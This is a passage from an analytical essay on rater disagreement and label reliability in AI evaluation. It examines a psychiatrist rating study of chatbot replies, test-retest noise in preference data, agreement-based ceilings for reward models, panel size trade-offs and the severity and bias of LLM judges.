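Jafari and colleagues write that higher harm scores mean more harm, and conclude that C saw the responses as both more harmful and less helpful than the others did. But in their printed rubric, a 5 means no foreseeable harm and a 1 means that death or irreversible harm is likely. If high scores had meant more harm, all three psychiatrists would have rated the typical response near the most harmful end of the scale. It is much more likely that C saw the least harm, along with the least empathy and the weakest boundaries.

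The averages in the table give a variance of about 0.06 for raters' general severity and about 0.18, three times as much, for the rater × criterion interaction, which is how much raters differ in their severity on particular criteria. This calculation isn't in the paper, and it is rough because there were only three raters. Eckes similarly found that language examiners' severity depended heavily on the criterion.

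A single correction for C's severity would therefore work badly, as it would for the stricter reviewer of the AI interviewer. It would add 0.22 points to every score, which is too little on boundaries, where C was 1.03 points below the panel, and would raise C's scores on harm, where C was already the most lenient.

The boundaries criterion covers how clearly the AI explains its limits and when the user needs professional help. C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, including 163 of the 170 that A gave a 4. Jafari and colleagues take the negative alpha as evidence that when one psychiatrist scored high, the others systematically scored low.

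A difference in strictness can produce a negative alpha even when no two raters rank any responses in opposite orders. If two raters give every response a 4 and a third gives every response a 2, alpha is −0.5. Alpha calculates the disagreement expected by chance from the whole pool of scores, where many pairs come from the same rater and so match. This makes the expected disagreement lower than the observed disagreement. The psychiatrists' intraclass correlation for boundaries was low but positive, with an interval from 0.051 to 0.123, so they ranked the responses slightly more alike than chance would predict. Most of the disagreement on this criterion seems to come from C's standard for it rather than from opposite reactions to particular responses.

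C's standard could still affect a comparison of the models. The psychiatrists disagreed most about boundaries when GPT-5 had written the response (an average distance of 0.921, compared with 0.758 for Grok-4, the next highest). C gave nearly everything a 2, so this is probably because A or B gave GPT-5 higher marks than the other models, and a panel of people like C would have seen almost no difference between them.

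### What the psychiatrists said

After the scoring, each psychiatrist gave an interview of 45 to 60 minutes. A first asked whether a response could hurt someone, and tended to pass a harmless response even if it offered little help. B asked whether the person would go on to seek help, and counted a response as a failure if it was safe but so cold that the person might close the chat. C cared most about cultural context. An AI can't know how isolated users are or what care they can reach, so C wanted it to admit its limits.

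C gave high marks for boundaries only when the AI reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional. C was surprised by how few responses contained this reminder, so the rule explains the long run of 2s well. A was satisfied if the response suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. Jafari and colleagues conclude that the disagreement comes from coherent clinical philosophies, not measurement error.

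But the rubric may also be part of the cause. A 4 requires a clear statement of the AI's role and, where warranted, a recommendation of professional care. A 2 is for a response that has no disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. Neither description fits a response that has no disclaimer but stays within its role and sensibly recommends a doctor. C could focus on the missing disclaimer and A on the good recommendation, and both could defend their scores from the rubric's wording. The developer could test this by asking about the disclaimer and the recommendation separately. If A and C gave the same answers, their disagreement would be about how to use the scale or how much a disclaimer matters, not about what the response contained.

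The interviews explain the harm scores less convincingly. Jafari and colleagues assume that C saw the most harm, and they connect this to C's concern with culture and therapeutic engagement. If C in fact saw the least, they explained the opposite of what the scores show. The researchers already knew the patterns in the scores when they analysed the interviews, and it is easy to find a coherent reason for a known pattern.

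Each approach also had only one representative, so we can't separate the approach from the person. A, B and C differ in specialty and experience (4, 13 and 8 years), and probably in their views on whether AI should offer mental health support at all. To separate the effect of approach from these differences, we would need several psychiatrists with each approach to score the same responses, and those who share an approach would have to agree with one another more than with the rest. Jafari and colleagues acknowledge that three American-trained psychiatrists can't represent the profession, and call their result an existence proof that needs replication.

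B also attributed disagreement to the fact that a response might suit one patient and harm another, and each rater has to imagine who is reading it. Two psychiatrists with identical views could give different scores because they pictured different patients. This explanation fits the HealthBench results, where raters disagreed more when users left out context.

### Whether a larger panel would help

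Jafari and colleagues claim that neither averaging nor a larger pool of raters can resolve the disagreement. The Spearman–Brown formula can test part of this claim. If one rater's scores have a reliability of ρ, the average of *n* raters has a reliability of

*n*ρ / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

For three raters, the formula gives 0.56 for active listening and 0.22 for boundaries, which match the paper's figures for the averaged scores. A reliability of 0.8 requires 4(1 − ρ)/ρ raters, or about 10 for active listening, 16 for empathy and 42 for boundaries.

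These numbers are rough. The interval for boundaries corresponds to anywhere from 29 to 75 raters. It also seems to come from resampling the responses, which would keep the same three people in every sample and so leave out most of the uncertainty about other psychiatrists. Still, unless these three are very unusual, two large panels would give nearly the same average even for boundaries, though the members of each panel would still disagree with one another.

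Even a precise average may not be worth knowing. Suppose A gives a response a 4 for boundaries and C gives it a 2, because the response recommends a doctor but has no disclaimer. The average is 3, which the rubric defines as a partial disclaimer, but neither psychiatrist saw one. Adding more people like A and C would make the average more precise but not a better description of the response. This is the strongest argument for Jafari and colleagues' objection to averaging.

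However, a panel can also be used to estimate something other than an average score, such as the share of psychiatrists who would find the response acceptable. Reporting that share keeps the disagreement visible, but estimating it precisely also takes a large panel. If the true share is 40%, the estimate from three psychiatrists has a standard error of 28 percentage points, while with 42 it is below 8. With only three psychiatrists, a developer can't tell whether a small minority or half the profession shares C's view. Larger panels are therefore useful even if every disagreement is legitimate.

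### How assessors arrive at a score

Medical schools have studied the same problem for longer, usually by asking assessors to explain their thoughts as they watch a recorded consultation. Assessors can differ in what they notice, what standard they compare it with, and how they combine their observations into a score.

People who watch the same recording don't notice the same things. In *Workplace-based assessment*, raters watched a trainee doctor with a patient who had a skin complaint. In their first comments, all the experienced raters and 92% of the less experienced ones mentioned some aspect of the doctor-patient relationship, but only 31% of the experienced raters and 50% of the others mentioned empathy. A rater who doesn't think about empathy unprompted may still score it if the rubric includes it, but perhaps from a vaguer memory.

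Raters can also notice the same fault and disagree about its importance. In *When words are your scalpel*, Li describes assessors deciding whether a learner was ready for more responsibility. Those who thought the learner was ready gave priority to how the learner exchanged information with the other person. They knew that the learner had missed some information, but attributed this to personal style or sound clinical judgement. When the assessors later saw a summary of everyone's views, the variation surprised and worried them. Raters of a chatbot could disagree in the same way about a warm reply that leaves out a warning.

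Raters also use different standards. Gingerich, Kogan and colleagues (2014), in *Seeing the ‘black box’ differently*, review research in which some assessors compared trainees with what they expected at that stage of training, while others used their own performance as the standard. The second standard is risky because practising doctors sometimes lack basic skills in taking a history or examining a patient. Some assessors couldn't explain their standard beyond a gut feeling. According to the guidelines on direct observation for medical teachers, recent experience often influences assessors' criteria, and first impressions can strongly influence their judgements. Raters of AI outputs have at least as many standards to choose from, including an ideal answer, the last chatbot they used and what they would have written themselves.

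Finally, raters combine their observations differently. Cai (2015), in *Weight-Based Classification of Raters and Rater Cognition in an EFL Speaking Test*, had 126 raters give overall judgements of imaginary candidates with different strengths and weaknesses in English. Cai used these judgements to work out how much weight each rater gave each criterion, and sorted the raters into three types. Some gave most weight to the form of the language, some to the content, and the rest balanced the two. Eckes (2008) found that raters of written work also differ in how they interpret and use the criteria.

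*Exploring assessor cognition as a source of score variability* connects such differences to variance components. The researchers ran a generalisability analysis of occupational therapy students' scores and then asked assessors to think aloud. The assessors generally agreed on which performances were stronger, but for the overall score they weighted the separate qualities differently or relied on a general impression, which helps to explain the interactions in the scores. Differences between the students' performances were still the largest source of variance, so raters can think quite differently and still produce useful scores.

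Scoring each quality separately addresses only the last of these three differences. The psychiatrists did this for eight qualities and still noticed different things and applied different standards.

### When the same rater scores twice

Interviews can't show whether a rater would give the same score next month. The psychiatrists scored each response only once, so nobody knows how much of their disagreement about particular responses was momentary. C's standard for boundaries can't have been momentary, since C applied it consistently to hundreds of responses.

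Having raters score the same items a second time can separate their momentary reactions from their stable ones, as in the invented variance study. The stable reactions would still show in the averages if each rater scored every item many times.

Jonsson and Svingby's review of rubrics found that teachers agree more with their own earlier marks than with other people's, which suggests that part of the disagreement is stable. For AI outputs, the most direct attempt to measure the unstable part is in *Position*, by Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), who argue that many ratings don't reflect genuine preferences. They draw on Converse (1964), who found that people's answers to some political questions changed almost at random between surveys, as if they had no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists call such answers non-attitudes.

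Ghafouri and colleagues searched PRISM, a public set of people's ratings of chatbot responses, for cases where one person rated nearly the same prompt more than once. They found 683 pairs of ratings, and in 136 of them (20%) the two scores were at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

That 20% doesn't measure occasion noise. Of the 136 pairs, 135 had identical prompts, but only 65 also had identical responses. In the other 71, the rater was scoring a different response, and even a perfectly consistent rater should often give it a different score.

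In 44 pairs, the prompt, response and model were identical, and the gap between the two scores averaged 35 points. But the researchers selected these pairs for their large gaps and don't report how many exact repeats received similar scores. Based on the published counts, anywhere from 7% to 100% of exact repeats could have had a large gap.

Some people still gave the same response very different scores. One person gave scores of 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions to the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" after a simple greeting. Another gave 87 one time and 54 another to a chatbot's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A third gave 47 and then 1 to a response that only repeated the prompt.

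Ghafouri and colleagues classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes. They attributed another 14 to preferences formed on the spot, as when a neutral answer seems balanced one day and evasive the next. Four looked like inattention or confusion about the task, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. They classed all 18 greetings and other routine exchanges as non-attitudes, largely because the coding rules assumed that nobody could plausibly have a preference about a greeting. The matching also doesn't seem to have covered the rest of the conversation, and a polite exchange of thanks might deserve a higher score after good advice than after bad.

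Their second dataset, PluriHarms, tests sensitivity to wording. A hundred people rated how harmful prompts were, from 0 to 100, and some prompts made the same request in different words. In 281 comparisons, a rater's two scores were within 15 points of each other 71% of the time and more than 30 points apart 17% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems, and 0 to another version of the same request. A study that used only one version of each prompt would record such a reaction as an interaction between rater and item, although the rater might have no stable view of the request.

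The less consistent raters in PluriHarms also gave harm scores about 13 points lower on average. Removing them changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the prompts. Ghafouri and colleagues treat this as evidence that inconsistency makes harm labels too permissive. However, a rater who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so the scale itself could produce some of this pattern. The data also don't show that the verdicts were better without those raters.

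Ghafouri and colleagues point out another limit of repeat ratings. If one rater always takes "helpful" to mean informative and another always takes it to mean supportive, both would pass any test of self-consistency and still disagree with each other. C's scores for boundaries would probably pass too, whether C was applying a defensible clinical standard or misreading the rubric.

### Tired raters and earlier items

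Some influences on a score have nothing to do with the item. Gingerich and colleagues describe experiments by Yeates and others in which assessors marked a middling performance lower if they had just seen a good one and higher if they had just seen a poor one. The effect was moderately large, and assessors may not have been aware of it, so an interview might not reveal it. *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects* uses data from an exam in which some examiners scored a recording early and others scored the same recording late, so the effect of position can be separated from the quality of the performance.

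The rater's condition may also matter. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under sustained stress may come to prefer different responses, such as ones that offer emotional validation sooner. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model on people's preferences.) They present this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain among such workers comes from those who label harmful content, and public datasets rarely record raters' workload, breaks or earlier tasks.

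Averaging would fail, by their argument, when the same influence affects every rater. If one rater is tired on Monday and another on Thursday, the effects mostly cancel. If everyone works long shifts, fatigue pushes all the scores the same way, and adding raters won't remove the bias. This bias also causes no disagreement, so agreement statistics can't detect it.

When raters' errors are positively correlated, a panel also provides less information than its size suggests. If the errors of any two raters have a correlation of *c*, then *n* raters provide as much information as *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)*c*) independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, a panel of 40 is equivalent to about 8 independent raters.

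A second round of rating can miss these effects if the conditions are the same as in the first. A rater who scores an item at the end of a long shift both times may give it the same score, so the effect of tiredness will look like a stable opinion. Changing the time of day and the item order between rounds reduces this risk.

### Error, ambiguity or legitimate difference

Gingerich and colleagues distinguish three views of why assessors differ, and recommend using all three. The first is that assessors apply the criteria wrongly and training can correct them. *Teaching raters to see*, a recent example, treats observing and interpreting a performance as skills that raters have to learn. The second is that human judgement is too limited and too easily swayed for training to help much, so the system has to compensate, for example by using more assessors. Both of these views assume that each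 performance has one true standard. The third is that experienced assessors may see different things that are all really present in the performance, so their differences may not be errors.

Researchers who work with AI data have had a similar argument. According to Jafari and colleagues' summary of the CrowdTruth framework, Aroyo and Welty hold that disagreement often comes from real ambiguity in the material, and that a single "correct" label throws this information away. Cabitza, Campagner and Basile (2023) go further and argue for a "perspectivist" approach, which keeps people's different judgements in the data. This approach has some practical support. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite work by Davani and colleagues in which models that kept individual raters' perspectives could do better than majority voting on subjective tasks.

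Ghafouri and colleagues object that all these methods assume raters have stable views to preserve. If somebody rates the same greeting 10 and 100, a model that reproduces both scores preserves nothing of value. They accept that people hold genuine views on many questions, and want researchers to check whether raters' views are stable before deciding how to treat disagreement.

A stable view isn't necessarily legitimate, though. A doctor who examines patients badly and judges others by how she does it herself may be wrong in the same way every time. Under the guidelines for medical teachers, assessors' idiosyncrasies are more acceptable when they rest on strong clinical evidence and good practice, so each explanation needs its own kind of evidence.

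| Explanation | What would support it | Evidence so far for AI outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Momentary error | The rater gives the same item a different score later | Striking cases in PRISM, but no overall rate |
| Misapplied criterion | The rater changes the score after rereading the rubric, before hearing other opinions | Little direct evidence |
| Ambiguity in the task | Raters agree more once they have clearer wording or the missing details | Higher disagreement in HealthBench when context was missing; a gap in the psychiatrists' rubric |
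| Legitimate difference | Raters keep their scores over time and with full information, can defend them, and agree with others who share their approach | Interviews with three psychiatrists |

Jafari and colleagues doubt that discussion between raters could resolve their disagreements. Raters might agree only to conform, one of them might have to abandon a clinical philosophy, and there may be no right answer. As B put it, "There's no blood test for a good response." These are good reasons not to force a consensus, but discussion can still be useful, because a rater who overlooked a sentence about suicide may want to correct the score once a colleague points it out. If raters first score alone, then exchange reasons, then score again in private, the developer can keep both sets of scores and see which disagreements remain.

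Jafari and colleagues also propose that raters declare their clinical approach before they start, so that each score comes with the approach behind it. Researchers could then test whether raters with the same approach agree. Declarations would work less well for reactions that raters don't know they have, such as marking a response down because it followed a better one.

Some disagreements have to be settled by a decision rather than by more evidence, as the choice of questions for the empathy checklist was. If a hospital decides that a chatbot must remind users that it isn't a professional, A's score of 4 for a response without the reminder becomes an error that training can correct. Until someone decides, A and C can each defend their score, and a developer who reports only the average has made the decision without disclosing it.

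## How reliable preference and quality labels can be

Developers use human judgements as labels when they train reward models on people's choices and test model raters against people's scores. A label is meant to record which response is better or how good a response is. A single label also depends on who gave it and when, because much of the disagreement between raters comes from momentary noise and from interactions between rater, item and criterion. This limits how well even a perfect model could match the label.

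### When one rater compares two responses

Suppose a rater privately scores responses A and B and picks the one with the higher score. In the notation of the variance model, with momentary noise counted as part of the interactions, the difference between the scores is

(μ + ν<sub>A</sub> + ν<sub>r</sub> + ν<sub>Ar</sub>) − (μ + ν<sub>B</sub> + ν<sub>r</sub> + ν<sub>Br</sub>) = (ν<sub>A</sub> − ν<sub>B</sub>) + (ν<sub>Ar</sub> − ν<sub>Br</sub>)

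The rater's severity, ν<sub>r</sub>, cancels. The first bracket on the right is the shared preference, the difference that suitable raters would see on average. The second is this rater's personal reaction to the two responses.

Two raters comparing the same responses often prefer different ones. The people who labelled training data for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human preferences, agreed with one another about 73% of the time, and a separate group of labellers about 77% (Ouyang et al., 2022). In OpenAI's earlier work on summaries, the researchers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

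Agreement isn't clearly higher in newer datasets, although their tasks are often harder. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) collected 5,651 comparisons of long research reports, with three experts judging each pair. Two experts agreed 71.4% of the time. Agreement was higher on law (kappa 0.50) than on the arts (0.35). In *STATe-of-Thoughts* (2026), people chose the more persuasive of two arguments and agreed only 56.0% of the time, slightly above the 50% expected from random choices. *Can the Environment Speak for Itself?* (2026) had three people compare each of 400 pairs of replies in dementia care, and their kappa was 0.52.

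### How well a perfect model could match one person

A simple model converts these agreement rates into ceilings. In this model, a rater's leaning is the difference between their two private scores for a pair, which is the sum of the shared preference and the rater's personal reaction. Both parts are assumed to be normally distributed around zero over many pairs, and different raters' personal reactions are assumed to be unrelated. The share of the variance in leanings that comes from the shared preference, ρ, is then also the correlation between two raters' leanings.

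Two raters agree when their leanings have the same sign. For two normal variables centred on zero, the probability of that is

agreement = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

The raters agree half the time when ρ is 0 and always when ρ is 1. Agreement of 73% implies that ρ = sin(0.23π), or about 0.66.

If one of the raters is replaced with a model that predicts the shared preference exactly, the model's correlation with the other rater's leaning is √ρ rather than ρ, because only one side of the comparison now contains a personal reaction. The square root of 0.66 is 0.81, for which the formula gives 80% agreement. A perfect model would therefore disagree with a single rater on one pair in five.

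The mean leaning of five raters is a better target because their personal reactions partly cancel. The Spearman–Brown formula gives its reliability as 5ρ/(1 + 4ρ), or 0.91, where ρ is the reliability of a single rater. The square root of 0.91 is 0.95, so the perfect model would match the mean about 90% of the time. If the developer keeps only the majority vote of the five, this match rate falls to about 88%, because a vote doesn't record how strongly each rater felt.

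| Two raters agree | ρ | Perfect model matches one rater | Perfect model matches the mean of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 0.19 | 64% | 76% |
| 65% | 0.45 | 74% | 86% |
| 71% | 0.62 | 79% | 89% |
| 73% | 0.66 | 80% | 90% |
| 77% | 0.75 | 83% | 92% |

The formula also links pairwise choices to the variance studies, because ρ is the generalisability coefficient for one rater when the criteria are fixed. That coefficient was 0.55 in the invented variance study, so two of its raters would pick the same reply from a random pair about 69% of the time, however much they differed in severity.

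### Why human agreement is not the ceiling

A model trained on experts' labels can agree with a random expert more often than two experts agree with each other. Suppose 80% of experts would choose report A from some pair. Two random experts agree on that pair with probability 0.8² + 0.2², or 68%, while a model that always picks the more popular report matches a random expert 80% of the time. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* is therefore mistaken in describing the experts' 71.4% agreement as a practical upper bound for any model trained on their labels.

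The same holds for any other split, except that the two figures are equal when a pair is unanimous or evenly divided. So if two experts agree on 71.4% of pairs overall, a model that always picks the report most experts prefer could match a randomly chosen expert on between 71.4% and 82.7% of pairs. The lower figure would require every pair to be either unanimous or evenly divided. The normal model gives 79%, or about 85% if the target is the majority vote of three experts.

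The paper's own model scored 65.7% on held-out pairs, where guessing would score 50%. That improvement over guessing is almost three quarters of what it would take to reach 71.4%, and the paper concludes that most of the remaining error comes from ambiguous pairs. But it is only about half of what it would take to reach 79%, so there may be a good deal left for a better model to learn.

A model isn't necessarily superhuman because it agrees with a panel more often than the panel's members agree with one another. In *STATe-of-Thoughts*, a model picked the majority's choice 72.0% of the time, while two people agreed with each other 56.0% of the time. Part of that gap arises because a majority's choice is less noisy than one person's. *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support, gives the same warning about its own results. On one of its three criteria, the two experts' kappa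 was only 0.40, yet both model raters reached at least 0.63 against the experts' average.

A fairer test compares the model and a person with the same target. *STATe-of-Thoughts* did this by removing one person at a time and comparing both that person and the model with the remaining people. In 84.1% of comparisons, the model agreed with the remaining people at least as often as the removed person did. This is good evidence that the model was closer to the shared preference than most individuals were, but it doesn't show that the model was close to the ceiling.

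### What the ceiling assumes

Like any generalisability coefficient, ρ depends on how much the responses differ. Agreement is lower when raters compare two good systems than when they compare a strong one with a weak one, so a ceiling from one dataset doesn't apply to another.

Raters may also share a habit, such as preferring longer responses. The calculation counts this habit as part of their shared preference, so a model that learned to write longer responses would match them better. The ceiling limits how closely a model can match these raters, and a model can get close to it without producing better answers.

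A model can exceed the ceiling if its input identifies the rater whose choice it is predicting. One of the emoji raters consistently gave more points for extra emojis, and a model with that rater's past scores could use the habit to predict the rater's next score. It would then predict a stable interaction as well as the shared preference, but it still could not predict the momentary part of the rater's reaction.

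A rater's preferences may vary a lot from one occasion to the next. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared pairs of responses, then compared the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same response both times in 68.0% of 75 comparisons. The rate was 58.6% when they had first called one response only slightly better, and it works out to 74% for the other 46 comparisons.

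These rates are rough because they come from ten people, and a scale with an "about the same" option gives people more ways to change their answer than a forced choice does. But the overall rate of 68.0% is no higher than the agreement between different experts on research reports. The paper therefore tests models only on pairs where people had called one item much better or much worse than the other, which makes the labels more dependable but leaves out the close decisions.

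### Weaker correlations and blurred comparisons

For scores, psychometricians usually express the ceiling as a correlation. Noise in either set of scores weakens the correlation between them, which they call attenuation:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(ρ<sub>x</sub>ρ<sub>y</sub>)

Here ρ<sub>x</sub> is the reliability of the model rater's scores and ρ<sub>y</sub> that of the human scores. Suppose a model rater is perfectly consistent and its scores correlate 0.80 with the scores an unlimited panel would give. In the invented study, with the criteria fixed, one person's scores have a reliability of 0.55, so the developer would observe a correlation of 0.59. Averaging four people's scores raises the reliability to 0.83 and the observed correlation to 0.73, even though the model is no better.

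In the essay-scoring audit *LLM Judges as Raters*, the best model's scores on one set of American school essays correlated 0.69 with a trained human rater's, while a second trained human's correlated 0.62. The model's correlation was higher than the second human's, but below the √0.62, or about 0.79, that a perfect model would reach if 0.62 is the reliability of one rater's scores.

Rearranging the formula gives an estimate of the true correlation, here about 0.88. The estimate depends on the accuracy of the reliability figure, which is uncertain with only two raters. The formula also assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to the raters' errors. If the model and the raters both give extra marks for length, the estimate will be too high.

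Noise also makes close systems look closer than they are. Suppose the shared preference favours system A's response on 60% of prompts, and each comparison uses a new prompt and a new rater. The table shows how often a single rater would choose A, and how many comparisons the developer needs for an 80% chance of detecting A's lead at the 5% significance level.

| ρ | Raters choose A | Comparisons needed |
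|---|---|---|
| 1 (no noise) | 60% | about 200 |
| 0.66 | 58% | about 300 |
| 0.19 | 54% | about 1,000 |

The number of comparisons a developer needs grows roughly in proportion to 1/ρ. If raters agree as little as those judging persuasiveness, the developer needs five times as many comparisons as with perfect raters. A developer who evaluates 200 prompts might easily miss the difference.

A developer can make an evaluation reliable by collecting more data, even when the ceiling for single labels is low. When ρ is 0.66, even a perfect model can match one rater's choice at most about 80% of the time. For one item's average, the ceiling rises with each added rater, from 90% with five to about 96% with 25. For a system's average, more items also help, but only more raters can average out individual tastes for particular systems.

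Raters' unrelated errors also partly cancel when a reward model is trained on thousands of labels, so the model can end up closer to the shared preference than any of the raters. Noisy labels make training slower and more expensive, but they needn't prevent the model from learning. Testing the reward model against single labels will still make it look worse than it is.

### More raters or more items

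A developer who can afford a fixed number of labels can collect one label for each of many items or several for each of a few. The better choice depends on what the labels are for.

In theory, one label per item is best for estimating a system's average. If N items each get K labels, all from different people, the error variance is σ²<sub>item</sub>/N + σ²<sub>rater</sub>/(NK), where σ²<sub>item</sub> is the variance between the system's items and σ²<sub>rater</sub> is the variance added by a single rater's reactions and noise. For a fixed budget of B = NK labels, this equals (Kσ²<sub>item</sub> + σ²<sub>rater</sub>)/B, which increases with K. In the invented study, the two variances are 0.25 and 0.26, leaving severity aside, so a budget of 400 labels gives a standard error of 0.036 with one rater per item and 0.056 with four.

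*Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024), a study of machine translation, found that rating every document once consistently gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many documents twice. It measured stability by resampling real ratings to simulate repeated evaluations and checking how often they ranked the systems in the same order.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict this, concluding that adding raters per item is often more effective than adding items, but its simulation addresses a different problem. It compares two classifiers that label the same items as the human raters, for instance marking comments as toxic, and treats the one whose labels are closer to the humans' as better. Model A's labels come from the same distribution as the humans', while model B's are mixed with random noise. Pandita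 and colleagues looked for the smallest number of human labels that would reliably show A to be better.

They measured closeness in several ways. Accuracy checks whether the model's most common label for an item matches the humans' most common label. Total variation compares the full distributions of labels, so a model scores badly if it always gives the same label to an item that splits people 60 to 40. The table gives the cheapest design for each measure in their main setting.

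| Dataset | Accuracy: total labels | Accuracy: labels per item | Total variation: total labels | Total variation: labels per item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Chatbot safety | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensive posts, 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

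One or two labels per item were enough in four of the five datasets when the metric was accuracy, but the best designs for total variation used dozens or hundreds. An earlier paper from the same group, *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (Homan, Korn and colleagues, 2024), also found that up to 100 responses per item could make results more reproducible on a fixed budget.

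The last two columns are unsuitable as a direct guide to designing real tests. With 1,000 labels in total and 120 per item, a test covers only eight items, and with 250 in total and 240 per item, it covers one. Such a test can work in the simulation because model B gets the same proportion of noise on every item. Real models fail on some kinds of prompt and not on others, and eight items would miss most of those failures. Confidence intervals for total variation were also narrowest with one to ten labels per item, so the best design depended on the statistical method. Pandita and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't checked their results by collecting new data.

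The simulation has no individual raters either, only independent draws for each item. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) adds them, and the number of labels required depended heavily on how the simulated labels were resampled. On several measures, that number rose from 500 to 2,500.

A developer who wants to rank systems should therefore spend most of the budget on new items. But if every item has only one rater, the developer can't measure how much raters disagree. Having several people rate a random subset costs little and gives an estimate of ρ, which the developer needs to work out the ceiling.

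### The right raters, the spread of opinion and missing context

More labels help only if they come from the people whose judgement matters. Suppose 60% of patients prefer the warmer of two replies, but only 30% of physicians do. A thousand physicians would give a very precise estimate of 30%. If the chatbot is for patients, that precision is misleading, and twenty randomly chosen patients would be a better guide. The arcsine formula doesn't account for this problem because it uses only agreement among the raters sampled, and physicians may agree with one another very well.

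Some developers train models to predict the distribution of labels instead of a single answer, for example that 60% of people would choose A. This keeps information that a majority vote discards and avoids penalising a model for uncertainty when people are divided. When each item has only a few labels, the distribution for any one item is uncertain, but a model can still learn from patterns across many items.

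The same distribution of labels can arise for different reasons. Suppose that for one pair of replies, 60% of users firmly prefer A and 40% firmly prefer B. For another pair, every user is nearly indifferent and picks A with a probability of 60%. If a large group of users each gives one label per pair, about 60% of the labels will favor A in both cases, and an ordinary reward model will learn the same slight advantage for A. Yet a developer could please nearly everyone in the first case by adapting the reply to the user, while in the second this wouldn't help because users' preferences don't differ.

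Asking the same people again would separate the two, because the users with firm preferences would all repeat their choices, while the indifferent ones would repeat them only 52% of the time. In a related distinction, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a person who picks A in 75% of contexts may have a real but weak preference that is worth training on, unless the choices follow irrelevant features such as the order of the responses.

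Supplying missing context is the only one of these remedies that might raise ρ. At best, adding the missing details would bring disagreement on HealthBench's incomplete prompts down from 28% to the 13% found on the others, and disagreement across all the tagged cases would fall from 19% to 13%. Adding details also changes the task. Real users will still omit them, and a developer may want to know how well the chatbot responds when they do.

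### Whether model raters lift the ceiling

A model rater doesn't get tired and can score every item, so it might be closer to the shared preference than a single person is. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared models and crowd workers with human coders on texts from 14 published papers. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.33 between models and coders and 0.20 between crowd workers and coders, and the models were closer to the coders in 11 of the 14 papers. So a model can be a better substitute for a trained coder than a crowd worker is, although an alpha of 0.33 is still low.

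Model raters also have their own severity and interactions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, 12 models each scored 977 Brazilian school essays three times, on a scale from 0 to 1,000.

| Source | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Essay and essay topic | 60.2% |
| Model's severity | 16.7% |
| Model × essay | 14.3% |
| Model × topic | 1.0% |
| Repeat scoring | 7.8% |

Severity makes up 42% of the disagreement, a large share compared with the human studies. The harshest and most lenient models were 219 points apart on average, but all the models' correlations with the human scores fell between 0.47 and 0.56, so someone choosing a model by correlation would not have noticed this gap. Replacing one model with its successor lowered scores by 133 points.

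The repeated scores also separate stable interactions from momentary noise, which was possible in almost none of the human studies. The stable model × essay interaction was nearly twice as large as the noise. Averaging repeated scores from the same model reduces the noise but doesn't correct the model's consistent tendency to score a particular essay too high or too low.

Calibration removed only part of the models' error. Estimating each model's severity from 100 human-scored essays and subtracting it reduced the typical error on other essays from 191 points to 160. Adjusting for how widely each model spread its scores brought the error down to 154. Some of the remaining error must be noise in the human scores, which no correction of the models can remove.

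Lin (2026) found something similar in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*. Lin combined 11 open models with different instructions and answer formats to make 880 raters, which used interview transcripts to estimate 189 people's answers to a depression questionnaire. The choice of model explained 30.0% of the variance in scores, and stable differences between the people explained 10.5%.

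Lin then looked at model raters that were reasonably good at ranking people by whether they had screened positive for depression. Two of these raters picked at random disagreed about whether to flag a person in 40% of cases. Nearly all of this disagreement seemed to come from differences in strictness, because the lenient raters flagged almost everyone the strict ones did and many more. Lin used 40 people's questionnaire answers to reset each rater's threshold so that it flagged about the right number of people. Accuracy rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement halved, but the raters still disagreed about one person in five because they differed in whom they ranked as most depressed, which the differences in strictness had hidden.

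The models in Lin's study were mostly small and none was at the frontier, so stronger ones may do better. Larger models ranked people better but were no better at choosing the threshold. The study also concerns patients' interviews rather than AI outputs.

Stronger models also show interactions between model and question. In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) had nine models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, answer ten questions about social media comments, such as whether a comment was insulting or called for violence. They fitted a many-facet Rasch model with an extra term for each combination of model and question. Of the 90 terms, 30 were statistically significant, though a significant term can still be small. Chance alone would produce about nine significant terms at the most lenient level they mark.

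The direction of these effects matters more for anyone who hopes to average them away, because a bias that all the models share remains in their average. After allowing for the models' general severity, all nine labelled comments as hate speech too often, and most labelled them as dehumanising people or endorsing genocide too rarely.

Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, measured how soon averaging stops helping. They used three collections of short texts that many people had labelled, for example by deciding whether one sentence follows from another. If people split 60%, 30% and 10% between three answers, the expected squared error of the shares in a random sample of those people is inversely proportional to the sample's size. Li and colleagues calculated the same error for a panel of 32 models and asked how many people would do equally well.

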